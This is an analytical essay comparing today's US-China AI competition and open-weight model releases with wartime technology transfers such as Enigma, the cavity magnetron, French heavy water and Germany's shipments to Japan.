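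Other comparisons make the race look almost even. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on another set of tests, LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Stanford University's AI Index had already described the gap as effectively closed in the spring, when Anthropic's top model led by 2.7%, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. These percentages are hard to convert into time, because if most good models score in the eighties on a test, a two-point lead may represent a few weeks of work or most of a year.

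Estimates in months avoid this problem, but they differ on the trend. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the centre probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing in cyber tasks. In July it estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

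The leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed, so measuring the gap between open and closed models is nearly the same as measuring the gap between the countries. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Either measurement could overstate how far behind China is, because a Chinese laboratory may have a better model that it hasn't released.

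Still, the Chinese laboratories are behind on nearly every measure, though none shows them too far behind to hope to catch up. Lichtman and colleagues expected firms like these, with a serious chance of winning, to keep their results to themselves.

### Why do they release their models?

Chinese openness and American secrecy fit Corollary 2 well. But if position in the race alone explained this pattern, Chinese laboratories should become more secretive as they approach the front. In July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's ranking of coding models. One ranking is weak evidence, but in this case a laboratory near the front was still releasing its work.

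A commercial explanation is at least as plausible. Mint reports that the Chinese market has more than 1,100 language models and a price war, and that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the industry might stay unprofitable until 2030. In that market, few customers would pay much for a model slightly better than the next one. A laboratory that gives away its weights can at least win users, including foreign companies that would hesitate to send their data to China. The Decoder mentions that Cursor, a US maker of coding tools, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one, and that this made Cursor's model much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

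A laboratory with too few chips to serve every customer has another reason to release its models for download. Hosting a model takes chips for every customer's request, whereas people who download it run it on their own. Similarly, Valentine and colleagues found strategic publication in the patent data mostly among firms with little money. But a chip shortage also delays the next model, which can leave a laboratory with less to release. Tom's Hardware describes how the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had pushed back its releases as a result.

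Reputation probably matters most to newcomers. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its success wiped about $1 trillion off US technology stocks in early 2025. An open model lets researchers everywhere check how good it is, which a small laboratory needs more than a famous one does. Regulation can also encourage open release. Mladenovic and colleagues mention that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its requirements, which lowers their costs.

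These explanations imply different stopping points for the releases. A laboratory that releases its work to win customers would stop once people were willing to pay for its model, one that does so because it lacks chips would stop once it had enough of them, and one that does so because it is behind would stop after taking the lead. A successful Chinese laboratory could gain paying customers, enough chips and the lead in the same year, so even a sudden turn to secrecy would not show which explanation was right.

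Open release is also probably not a single state policy. Gul describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three leading American companies. Competing Chinese developers can all choose openness because they face the same market, without any instruction from Beijing. The state still funds part of the industry, and Stanford's report warns that private investment figures probably understate China's total spending for this reason. Beijing also almost certainly knew about the releases, so they count as transfers even if it only allowed them.

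This may not be a transfer by a losing side. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) presented the 3% gap as the lowest on record and described other Chinese developers as increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances. China Daily is a state newspaper with reason to sound confident, so the article is weak evidence of what officials believe in private, but it doesn't support the idea that China is giving away its AI because it expects to stay behind.

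The releases also provide little evidence of how China would treat its allies. Russia can download a public model as easily as Britain can, so China doesn't have to choose between them. Evidence that China shares selectively would have to come from things that aren't public, such as unreleased models, training methods, chips or visiting engineers.

### Meta stayed closed

Meta's choices are hard to explain by its position in the race alone. It published the weights of its earlier Llama models but kept its main Muse models closed in 2026, although it was still behind. Tom's Hardware places Meta with OpenAI and Google, between the best Chinese model and Anthropic's. Meta therefore seems to have much the same reason to open its models as the second player in the example.

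Corollary 2 can fit this case if Meta's release would have helped the leaders more than it helped Meta. But nobody has measured either gain, so the corollary can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact. A more useful explanation, based on Lichtman and colleagues' condition, is that Meta may believe it has a real chance of overtaking the leaders and so has more to lose by giving its work away. Meta also has plenty of chips and billions of users, so it needs outsiders less than a Chinese start-up does to run and spread its models. These two explanations suggest that being behind leads to openness mainly when a developer is also short of resources or has little hope of winning.

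### The leader holds back, even from allies

The United States has mostly behaved like the leader in the example. Its government has made it harder for Chinese laboratories to rent advanced chips abroad. American developers keep their best models closed, and in October Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences against distillation.

Washington has also restricted access for friendly countries. In June 2026 it issued an export order covering Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It later eased the order, and it reportedly also withdrew its autumn request about Britain's AI Security Institute. The model of Mladenovic and colleagues does not explain why a leader would restrict its allies. If the leader gives its AI model only to an ally at 40, the ally rises to 55, but the strongest rival stays at 80 and the leader's payoff is still 20.

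The risk of a leak could explain why the side behind gives its work away. Suppose the leader shares a model with an ally, and there is a 10% chance that it reaches the rival, which would gain 15 points from it. The leader then expects to lose 1.5 points by sharing, and will share only if the ally offers something worth more, such as testing, intelligence or military help. Hosted access would lower the risk. The side that is behind would lose less from a leak, since the leader already has something better and would gain little.

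The leader's caution also gives the trailing side an opportunity that the model leaves out. A government that has seen Washington restrict access and then relent may prefer a weaker AI model that nobody can take back. If enough governments share that preference, a trailing state can gain influence by letting its companies publish their models, even if the releases don't narrow the leader's advantage.

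## What did Poland, France and Britain share in 1939 and 1940?

Between July 1939 and September 1940, Poland, France and Britain each gave a friendly country some of their most secret technology. Germany threatened all three, and had defeated Poland and France by the end of June 1940. That summer, the United States pressed France and Britain about what would happen to their navies, and neither would simply promise to send its ships across the Atlantic.

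### Poland gives away Enigma

The German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose wired wheels, or rotors, replaced each letter with another and changed the replacement at every keystroke. To read the messages, an outsider needed to know the wiring of the rotors and the settings for the day. According to the Science Museum's *Breaking Enigma*, the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring using intercepted messages, a less secure commercial version of the machine and secret information from the French military. Poland had been reading German messages since 1933 but had told neither Britain nor France, even though France had helped.

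Polish, French and British codebreakers first met in January 1939. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cryptologic Bytes* (2014) describes a stalemate in which neither the British nor the Poles would reveal what they knew. By July the Poles had changed their minds. *What's the context?* (2019), by historians at the British Foreign Office, attributes this to the growing threat. Hitler had taken over Czechoslovakia in March, Britain had promised to help Poland if Germany attacked, and the Polish General Staff wanted closer links with both allies. On 30 June the head of the Polish signals bureau told his French counterpart that there was a new development, although the only change was that Poland was now willing to share.

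Poland was also running out of the means to break Enigma. In December 1938 the Germans increased the number of available rotors from three to five. The machine still used three at a time, so the number of possible arrangements rose from 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. The Poles searched for settings with an electromechanical device called the *bomba*. They needed one for each arrangement, so they now needed ten times as many. The Science Museum notes that they knew further success would take international cooperation and money.

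In late July, at Pyry, in a forest near Warsaw, the Poles showed the French and British everything they had, including Enigma's wiring and the design of the *bomba*. They also gave each ally a replica of the Enigma machine. Britain's reached London on 16 August, according to Poland in Exile, a history website. Germany invaded Poland sixteen days later. The Poles do not seem to have asked for anything in return. Britain had already promised to help them, and better intelligence would make that help more useful.

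The Foreign Office historians estimate that the handover saved the British at least a year. Tony Comer, a former historian of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, goes further in RUSI's *Poland’s Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK’s SIGINT Operations*. He sees no reason to think the British would ever have found the missing part of the solution, since colleagues had laughed at the one person who guessed it. That is probably too strong, because a captured machine would have revealed the wiring, but Britain clearly gained a great deal. Britain could also afford machines that Poland could not. The head of its Secret Intelligence Service put £100,000 into the Bombe, a new machine that Alan Turing designed after the Polish example. Britain eventually built more than 200 of them.

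Poland got much less in return. Its allies declared war on Germany but could not save Poland. The Polish codebreakers escaped to France and kept working there. When Rejewski and his colleague Henryk Zygalski reached Britain in 1943, the British kept them away from the Enigma work that the two men had made possible.

### France sends a cathode, then its heavy water

In early May 1940, days before the German attack in the west, Maurice Ponte of the French radio company CSF brought a magnetron, a vacuum tube that generates short radio waves for radar, to the laboratories of the British General Electric Company (GEC) at Wembley. Its cathode, the heated part that emits electrons, was coated with oxide and could emit far more electrons in a short pulse than the plain metal cathode the British were using. GEC's engineers adopted the oxide-coated cathode. The IET's *GEC Wembley Laboratories and the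 Cavity Magnetron* mentions a new type of cathode among the changes that made the British magnetron fit for use, and dates the prototype's test to 29 June. By then France had been out of the war for a week. But France was not losing when Ponte travelled. The front had barely moved since the autumn, and the two governments were already sharing radar knowledge as allies.

France sent its stock of heavy water to Britain in June 1940, as the German army advanced. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The physicist Frédéric Joliot and his group in Paris thought it could keep a nuclear chain reaction going in ordinary uranium. In March, a French agent had obtained about 185 kilograms, almost the entire world stock, from its Norwegian producer before Germany could get it. In June, the French armaments ministry moved the stock to Bordeaux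 and sent it to Britain on a coal ship with two of Joliot's colleagues, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski. They landed on 21 June, the day before France signed the armistice.

France's transfer is the closest parallel from these years to a losing state with AI. The government knew it was beaten and had only days to act. Officials with the authority to decide chose an ally that was still fighting and sent the experts along with the material. They had little time to negotiate anything in return. Joliot stayed behind, and when German officers asked about the heavy water, he reportedly told them it had gone on another ship, which had sunk.

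The transfer of French nuclear research to Britain did not affect the war much. Halban and Kowarski continued their experiments in Cambridge and found evidence that a heavy-water reactor would work, but a British scientific delegation concluded in November 1940 that such research was probably irrelevant to the war. France also lost its say over the work. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would pass atomic information to anyone else without the other's consent, which also applied to France.

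### Why Britain gave away the magnetron

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. A narrower beam locates a target more precisely. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. British airborne radar in 1940 used waves about 1.5 metres long, so a beam 8 degrees (0.14 radians) wide would have required an aerial more than 10 metres across, which no fighter could carry. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an aerial about 70 centimetres across would produce the same beam width, but neither British nor American engineers had a transmitter powerful enough at that wavelength.

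The cavity magnetron solved this problem. It is a copper block with a round hole in the middle and a ring of smaller cavities opening into it. A cathode in the centre emits electrons. A voltage pulls them outwards while a magnet bends their paths, so they circle past the openings. This makes currents in the cavity walls oscillate at a rate that depends on the cavities' size, and the energy leaves as microwaves. John Randall and Harry Boot first got one to work at Birmingham University on 21 February 1940. According to the IET, they could hardly believe how much power it gave.

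Their device needed a large laboratory electromagnet. GEC redesigned the device as a sealed tube with a permanent magnet, but made the first ones in its laboratories because the need was too urgent to wait for a factory. Britain's electrical industry was already busy with other war work, while the United States had an enormous radio industry and was not at war. Lord Lothian, the British ambassador in Washington, said openly that Britain probably wanted to use that industry's full resources more than it wanted anything else (quoted in Sherman, 2016, *The First Americans*, a history published by the US National Security Agency).

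Britain had first tried to trade secrets with the United States. Sherman writes that the US Army and Navy repeatedly refused to share the Norden bombsight, which helped aircraft bomb accurately from high altitude. Britain offered its submarine detection system, but the American naval technology it might have received in return was either less advanced than its own or could not legally be exported. The government scientist Henry Tizard concluded that Britain should give its secrets away and rely on American factories for production. Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt disagreed at first. Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, adds that the British feared the magnetron's design would reach German intelligence through the Americans.

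By June the military leadership supported Tizard's plan. Churchill approved the mission on 30 June, on condition that he heard beforehand which secrets it would reveal. On 8 July Lothian wrote to Roosevelt that Britain did not want "a bargain of any description" but hoped that the United States would reciprocate. Offering the secrets without a bargain avoided the usual difficulty of selling them, but it was a gamble, because Roosevelt could not promise much in return even if he was grateful. Congress had just forbidden sales of military equipment unless the heads of the Army and Navy certified it as surplus.

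Tizard flew out on 14 August, the day after Germany began its main air assault on Britain, and the rest of his team followed by sea with a trunk of documents and one magnetron. WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) recounts that some members of the mission met the American scientist Alfred Loomis at a Washington hotel on 19 September. Both sides were cautious at first. The British described their early-warning radar and learned that the US Navy had a very similar system. The Americans admitted that they could not get further with their own 10-centimetre radar because they lacked a powerful transmitter. The British then showed them the magnetron, which produced about 10 kilowatts at that wavelength.

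When engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories X-rayed the magnetron, they found eight cavities, although the drawings showed six. They had to cable GEC in Britain for an explanation, which they could not have got if Britain had fallen by then. The designer had asked for a few prototypes with different numbers of cavities, and nobody had had time to change the drawings. Bell copied the sample.

Bell made its first 30 magnetrons in October 1940, and production passed a million by the end of the war. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up a Radiation Laboratory, which employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak. Brittain counts more than 100 radar systems based on the magnetron, and more than $2 billion of American wartime spending on radar. The new radar sets came too late for most of the German bombing of Britain, but they later helped aircraft find surfaced submarines.

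The British did not at first tell the Americans about Enigma, so a US government publication on GovInfo exaggerates when it describes them as willing to give "virtually unlimited access" to their secrets without any quid pro quo. The head of the Secret Intelligence Service met Roosevelt's envoy in July 1940 and did not mention it. When American codebreakers visited Britain early in 1941, Enigma was initially off limits. Sherman reports that the British changed their minds after the visitors explained how they had broken Japan's main diplomatic cipher and gave them a copy of the machine that decrypted it. So Britain shared the secret that needed factories but withheld Enigma, which it could exploit itself, until the Americans offered something comparable.

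### What Britain got back

Britain got American help in return slowly and through separate deals. In September 1940 it received fifty old American destroyers in exchange for letting the United States build bases on British territory in the western hemisphere. It did not yet get the bombsight. From 1941 it received American radar sets and much larger supplies of weapons on credit.

Britain fared worst with the atomic bomb. Tizard's team had told the physicist Enrico Fermi about British calculations suggesting that a bomb was possible, and British work later helped convince Washington to build one. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a memorandum, reproduced in *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal*, about the project, which the British code-named Tube Alloys. They promised full military and commercial collaboration, even after Japan's defeat, unless both countries agreed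 to end it.

Roosevelt died seven months later. Congress knew nothing of the promise, and American officials could not find their copy, which someone had misfiled. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The two countries continued to cooperate in other fields. A 1950 policy statement in the State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* calls for a full and frank exchange of military information except in certain declared fields. Congress relaxed the nuclear rules later in the 1950s.

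Britain was on the winning side, and its closest ally still broke a written promise to it within two years. A state that gives away its AI because it is losing would have even less power to hold the recipient to a promise. The losing state should probably count only on what it gets immediately or what the recipient will want to do anyway.

### The Royal Navy as leverage

Britain could still use the magnetron after sharing it, but a state that hands over its fleet no longer has one. Washington also worried most about warships, because the United States could lose control of the Atlantic if Germany acquired the British and French navies.

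On 15 May 1940 Churchill asked Roosevelt for destroyers and aircraft, and said the same day that if the worst happened, his government would move to Canada and take the fleet with it, according to a US Army history on ibiblio. Roosevelt replied, in a telegram published by the State Department, that lending destroyers would need the approval of Congress. On 20 May Churchill sent a less reassuring message, which he reprinted in his war memoirs (Distributed Proofreaders Canada edition). He wrote that he would never surrender, but that if others took over and had to negotiate, the fleet would be their only bargaining counter with Germany. Nobody could blame them for using it, he said, if the United States had abandoned Britain.

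Roosevelt took this seriously. On 28 May he said several times that nothing would be worse in the end than the surrender or destruction of the British fleet, according to a cablegram from Richard Casey, the Australian minister in Washington. Stanley Bruce, Australia's representative in London, cabled on 1 June that the British government now recognised this anxiety as the most important factor in getting American help. Three days later he cabled that Churchill did not want the president to assume the fleet would cross the Atlantic whatever happened.

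Churchill gave the reason to the Canadian prime minister on 5 June. He said the Americans must not become too comfortable with the idea of a British collapse that would give them the fleet and the empire, "minus Great Britain". If they were sure of getting the fleet anyway, Britain's defeat would harm them less and they would have less reason to prevent it. In the same way, a losing state that stores its AI model with an ally for safekeeping could weaken the ally's interest in rescuing it.

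The threat worked only if British defeat seemed possible, but the more likely defeat seemed, the less sense it made to send Britain weapons that Germany might capture. The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wrote that arming Britain would have made no sense if he and Roosevelt had expected it to surrender. Churchill therefore kept saying that he would fight on, while warning that a successor might not. One of his closest associates made this message even less clear by telling the American ambassador that the fleet would not surrender in any event, according to a telegram published by the State Department.

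It is hard to say how much the leverage achieved. The destroyers came only in September, after Roosevelt's envoy had returned from London convinced that Britain would survive. Sherman treats this as an important influence. Churchill also reaffirmed that Britain would not surrender its fleet, but he never agreed to send it away in advance. When US naval authorities suggested in June that Britain ship ammunition and repair materials for the fleet across the Atlantic, he saw no need.

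### France keeps its fleet

France had far fewer options. On 17 June, the day it asked for an armistice, Roosevelt warned Admiral Darlan, the head of the French navy, that failing to keep the fleet out of German hands would fatally damage France's chances of preserving its empire and regaining its independence (ibiblio, 1940). According to a telegram from the American diplomat Anthony Biddle, the French foreign minister replied that France would never surrender the fleet to the enemy. It might send the ships overseas or sink them, but he could not promise that they would join the British.

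Germany asked for less than the Americans feared. Joseph Kennedy, the US ambassador in London, reported that the armistice required most of the French fleet to gather in port and disarm under German or Italian control. Germany declared that it would not use the ships in the war, apart from those needed for coastal patrols and minesweeping. The British did not believe this and urged Darlan to hand the fleet to Britain or the United States, or else to scuttle it. France signed the armistice, and the fleet stayed under French command.

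In a letter that Churchill printed in his memoirs, Darlan later wrote that he had refused to send the ships to British ports because Germany would have responded by occupying all of France and North Africa. The armistice left part of France unoccupied, so the government still had territory to lose. Churchill attributed the refusal to ambition. By his account, Darlan said on 17 June that he would order the fleet to leave, then changed his mind the next day after becoming minister of marine. Neither man is a neutral witness, and Darlan wrote his letter in December 1942, when he had changed sides and needed to justify himself. But his explanation fits the theory that a loser holds back when it expects restraint to earn it milder terms.

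France's restraint did not satisfy Britain, which could not rely on France to keep its word. On 3 July a British squadron told the French admiral at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria to join the British, sail to a British port or the West Indies under guard, or sink his ships within six hours. He refused, and the British opened fire and killed about 1,300 French sailors. In November 1942, when German troops entered the unoccupied zone, the French navy scuttled its ships at Toulon, as Darlan had promised. Churchill acknowledges that Germany never used a French ship against Britain.

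In the same week, a defeated France sent its heavy water abroad and kept its fleet at home. The heavy water fitted on one ship and Germany had not made it a condition of peace, so France could send it away without risking the armistice. The fleet was the most valuable thing France still had to offer, and the Germans knew where it was. A losing government's AI model could be like the heavy water or like the fleet. The file would be easy to move, but if the victor knew about the model and demanded it, the country could lose its peace terms by sending it to an ally.

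### Was Britain losing?

Every government that shared did so with a country that had the same enemy, although the United States was not yet at war. Poland and Britain also gave their secrets to countries that could build more machines than they could. In June, France mostly wanted to keep the heavy water from the Germans. Fear of capture mattered less in Poland's decision, and in Britain's case it also discouraged sharing, since each side worried that the other would let its secrets reach Germany.

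Another condition was that sharing did not weaken the giver's own defences. In mid-May 1940 the British Cabinet agreed to send ten more fighter squadrons to France, but it refused later requests that would have cut into the last twenty-five, which it wanted to keep for Britain's defence. Britain could share the magnetron without losing any aircraft.

From Washington, Britain looked like a losing side. In early July Roosevelt put its chance of survival at one in three, according to *Churchill and American Aid*, an interview with a historian. The army had come home from Dunkirk without most of its heavy equipment, and according to Churchill, fewer than 500 tanks were left in the country, more than half of them light.

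The British government's own expectations are harder to establish. On 16 June Churchill told the prime ministers of the dominions that the situation was not beyond Britain's strength, because an invading army would have to cross the sea against a stronger navy and the fighter force was as strong as ever. But the message was meant to keep the dominions in the war. The study *To continue alone* argues that Churchill's defiant statements to Roosevelt were partly calculated to win American help. He also claimed in his memoirs that making peace was never thought worth a place on the Cabinet's agenda, although the War Cabinet had argued for days in late May about whether to explore terms through Italy.

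The British government's actions are better evidence. It made no preparations to send the fleet away, and it asked American industry for equipment that would take a year or more to arrive, which would have been pointless if it had expected to be beaten by the autumn. By the time Loomis saw the magnetron, Hitler had postponed the invasion. The government knew Britain was in great danger but probably did not expect to lose. Poland was in a similar position in July 1939, since it expected a German attack but also expected its allies to help. Of the governments that shared, only the French one that sent the heavy water clearly meets the definition of a losing side.

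## What did Germany give its allies as it lost?

France had only days in June 1940 to decide what to send abroad, but Germany lost over more than two years, so we can follow how its terms for sharing technology changed as its prospects got worse. Its main partner was Japan, which had signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy in September 1940. In 1941 German officials haggled with Japan over licences. By 1945 they were sending jet aircraft and the engineers who knew how to build them, but very little could get through.

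### Haggling while the route was open

Germany promised Japan technical assistance in a secret annex to the pact. The Japanese army and navy each sent a mission to Berlin in December 1940, and in February they asked for artillery, radar, aircraft, submarine parts and machine tools. Weapons and Warfare's *Transportation Problems*, an unsigned history, reports that the German navy wanted to grant only requests that would soon help Japan fight Britain and the United States, and that German manufacturers feared Japan would pass their methods to the Americans or compete with them after the war.

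Hitler was more generous because he wanted Japan to attack Singapore. On 5 March 1941 he ordered the armed forces to meet Japan's requests fully and not to insist on anything in return. The ministries delayed anyway. The foreign ministry wanted to use the requests as leverage in trade talks, and officials then took from June to September to agree on a shorter list. The head of the ministry's economic division wrote that the list was meant to keep the Japanese "on our side". He also reported that the military objected to revealing secrets, that the economic agencies objected to giving valuable knowledge to a competitor on credit, and that all of them said German factories had no capacity to spare.

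Germany finally offered 62 items in February 1942, and Japan asked for 216 in July. The Japanese wanted to buy one or two samples of each weapon and copy them, but German firms and the high command wanted them to buy the expensive manufacturing licences too. Japan appealed to Hitler, who allowed it to buy samples without licences. Another dispute, over what Japan owed the chemical company IG Farben for its synthetic-oil technology, lasted until August 1943, according to *When economics, strategy, and racial ideology meet* (Kowner, 2017).

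Japan was just as guarded. Before the submarine I-30 left for France in April 1942, the Japanese navy replaced its advanced oxygen-driven torpedoes with an older model. *Surface Blockade Runners*, an American history of wartime signals intelligence, reports German complaints that Japan would not let Germans watch the loading of their own supply ships at Singapore. Yet in September 1942 Japan asked Germany for a million tons of steel and an unspecified amount of aluminium. Germany replied that it had no ships to carry that much steel and that its own air force needed the aluminium.

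### From merchant ships to submarines

Until June 1941, goods could cross the Soviet Union by rail. Germany's invasion closed that route and left only the sea. Merchant ships known as blockade runners tried to slip past the Allied navies, mostly in winter, when fog and storms helped to hide them. An American intelligence report, *Blockade-Running Between Europe and the Far East by Submarines, 1942-44* (1944), counted their voyages:

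| Season | Left Europe for the Far East | Arrived | Left the Far East for Europe | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–42 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| 1942–43 | 17 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 1943–44 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The figures vary between sources. Weapons and Warfare's *Japanese Type B submarine visits Germany in 1942* reports that eight ships reached the Far East in each of the first two seasons, carrying 32,500 tons in the first and 24,447 tons in the second. By either count, nearly everything Japan received from Germany by sea after June 1941 came on 15 or 16 merchant ships, the last of which left France in the spring of 1943. No other ships could have carried heavy machinery, yet some of these sailed partly empty, presumably because German officials were still negotiating or the manufacturers had not delivered.

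Allied codebreakers helped close the route. The British had been reading German naval Enigma messages since 1941, using methods that built on what Poland had given them in 1939. They could not read the U-boat messages from February 1942, when Germany introduced a four-rotor machine, until December. To stop U-boats from sinking German merchant ships by mistake, the naval command told U-boat captains where to expect each ship and how to recognise it. In February 1943 such messages revealed the disguise and approximate route of the *Hohenfriedburg*, and an Allied cruiser sank it.

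Submarines then took over from merchant ships. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had been unwilling to move any from the Atlantic while his campaign there was succeeding (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961). A submarine could carry only 80 to 300 tons, while the merchant ships that reached the Far East in 1941–42 carried about 4,000 tons on average. Germany also gave Italy some modern U-boats in exchange for seven larger submarines to use as freighters. Three of the seven reached Southeast Asia.

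The American report lists 35 submarines that left Europe for the Far East up to November 1944. Twenty arrived and one was still at sea. The other 14 sank or surrendered, including 10 of the 18 that left in 1944. Kowner calculates that submarines left Europe for Asia with 2,070 tons of cargo in 1944 and 1945, of which 869 tons arrived, less than a single merchant ship had typically carried.

The losses included about 3.7 million steel balls for bearings, about 95 of 106 tons of mercury, 20 of 26 code machines and at least four of eight sets of Würzburg ground radar. When Allied troops approached the French port of Lorient in the summer of 1944, the Germans destroyed goods still awaiting shipment to Japan, including another 70 code machines.

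### Better terms, fewer deliveries

In January 1943, as his army at Stalingrad was collapsing, Hitler decided to give Japan two modern submarines, although the German navy disagreed. He hoped Japan would learn from the design and sink more Allied ships. One reached Japan that year, but American forces sank the other in the Atlantic in May 1944. Japan also became more open, and in 1943 it sent Germany blueprints of the oxygen-driven torpedo that it had removed from the submarine I-30 the year before.

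In March 1944 a new agreement on manufacturing rights freed Japan from paying for licences and technical data. Germany had released only fully developed weapons in the early years, but now Japan could also get the newest aircraft, including the Me 163 rocket fighter and the Me 262 jet. Accounts differ on the V-2 rocket. Kowner writes that a U-boat handed over blueprints for it near Madagascar as early as April 1943, whereas Weapons and Warfare claims that Germany offered the data and Japan refused them.

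The new terms came two months after Germany gave up sending merchant ships. Waiving the fees probably cost Germany little by then, because its companies could hardly expect to enforce licences in Japan after Germany lost the war. Germany still charged for some equipment. In 1944 it sold Japan a Tiger tank, but the tank stayed in France because no available submarine could carry it. In September the German army took the tank back and lost it on the Western Front.

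### The voyage of U-234

U-234, a large German minelaying submarine converted to carry cargo, left Norway for Japan on 15 April 1945, about two weeks before Hitler's death. According to *Fortuitous Failure* (Kolb, 2000), a review of Joseph Scalia's book about the voyage, the cargo included drawings of the Me 163 and Me 262, plans for aircraft factories, warships and V-weapons, and examples of radar equipment, bombsights and a glider bomb.

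Scalia considers the twelve passengers more valuable than the cargo. They included the air force general Ulrich Kessler, who was to advise Japan on using jet and rocket fighters against bombers, and Heinz Schlicke, a radar specialist. August Bringewald had been in charge of producing the Me 262, and Franz Ruf designed machines for making aircraft parts. Two Japanese naval officers, Hideo Tomonaga and Genzo Shoji, were returning home. Germany had rarely sent technicians to Japan before, so this shipment might have been much more useful than earlier ones if it had arrived a year or two sooner.

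Sources disagree on how many aircraft U-234 carried. The Health Physics Society Newsletter's *U-234* (1997) mentions two Me 262s, Kolb mentions three complete Messerschmitts, and Laird's *Germany's Last Mission* (2018) mentions only parts of the new jet. Scalia's book also gives two different weights for the cargo, 300 tons in one place and 162 in another.

The submarine also carried 560 kilograms of uranium oxide in ten containers. According to Kolb, Japan wanted it as a catalyst for making synthetic aviation fuel. Japan probably meant to enrich the uranium, according to the newsletter, which relies mainly on a book about a secret Japanese bomb project. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, an isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. But by the newsletter's own account, nobody knows what Japan would have done with the material, and bombing had destroyed the laboratory in Tokyo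 a few days before U-234 sailed.

Kolb's label for the oxide, "U235", is misleading because there is no good evidence that Germany could enrich uranium on a useful scale. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% U-235, so the cargo would have contained roughly 3.5 kilograms of U-235, less than a tenth of the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. Japan had no working plant to separate it. Laird repeats the speculation that Japan planned to scatter the material over San Francisco, but uranium oxide is only weakly radioactive.

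Germany surrendered while U-234 was in the Atlantic, and Japan broke off relations. The captain, Johann-Heinrich Fehler, chose to surrender to the Americans rather than the Canadians. Tomonaga and Shoji killed themselves. Fehler threw the new acoustic torpedoes and microfilms of secret documents overboard but left most of the cargo intact. An American destroyer escort intercepted the submarine in mid-May, so the United States got the jets, and some of the passengers later worked for it. A British submarine had already sunk U-864, which carried a similar cargo, off Bergen, Norway, in February.

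### What Japan managed to build

Japanese engineers often had to work with only part of a design. The submarine I-29 left Lorient in April 1944 with German equipment and reached Singapore in July, where its passengers went ashore. Twelve days later, an American submarine sank I-29 on its way to Japan. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, reports that the Japanese based their version of the Me 163, the Shusui, on a flight operations manual because the parts had sunk. Weapons and Warfare mentions blueprints that had gone ahead by air. The two accounts may be compatible, but in either case the engineers had no complete German aircraft to copy.

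The Japanese expected to have the rocket fighter in production by March 1945 but tested the first one only in July. In their hurry, they used an airfield known to be too small for safety and loaded very little fuel to keep the aircraft light. During the steep climb after take-off, the fuel level dropped below the tank's outlet, the engine stopped and the aircraft crashed. Mitsubishi, the manufacturer, had to redesign the fuel system, and Japan surrendered before the next prototype engine was ready.

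Japan's first jet, the Kikka, drew a good deal on the German Me 262. It first flew on 7 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Hiroshima, and was damaged on its second test flight. Japan never began producing the type of submarine that Hitler had given it.

Better drawings would not have solved all these problems. Submarines could not carry rolling-mill equipment, presses or machine tools, so after the merchant ships stopped, the Japanese in Europe sold, leased or returned theirs. Japan could therefore receive the design of an engine but not the machines for making its parts. More than 120 tons of special steel for aircraft engines sank with the submarines, and at least 500 tons more seem to have been waiting in Europe. According to Scalia, quoted by Laird, German observers in Japan complained that factories lacked standardised methods, technical staff and machine tools. By 1944 American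 air raids and shortages of raw materials were also disrupting production.

Japan did better with German designs that were simpler or had arrived earlier. It licensed a Daimler-Benz aircraft engine before it attacked the United States. Kawasaki built a version for the Ki-61 fighter, and about 3,000 of these aircraft were built before the war ended, although the engine was often unreliable. Germany also supplied its allies with more than 70,000 rifle-grenade launchers. Finland, Italy and Japan made their own copies, according to the Small Arms Defense Journal. An ordinary workshop could probably make a grenade launcher, but a jet engine needed special alloys and precise machining that Japan could not easily provide in 1945.

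### Ten more weeks with Finland

Germany could help Finland much faster, because its ships and aircraft only had to cross the Baltic. The two countries were fighting the Soviet Union together, but Finland had explored a separate peace in the spring of 1944, so Germany had restricted arms deliveries. In June a Soviet offensive broke through the Finnish lines, and Finland lost the city of Vyborg on 20 June.

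Finland urgently needed weapons that could stop Soviet tanks. Germany sent aircraft, assault guns, and two anti-tank weapons that infantry could carry, the Panzerfaust and the Panzerschreck. The first deliveries arrived before Finland had promised anything. But Germany's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, flew to Helsinki on 22 June and demanded a political commitment in return for further help. On 26 June President Risto Ryti signed a letter promising that neither he nor any government he appointed would make peace without German agreement.

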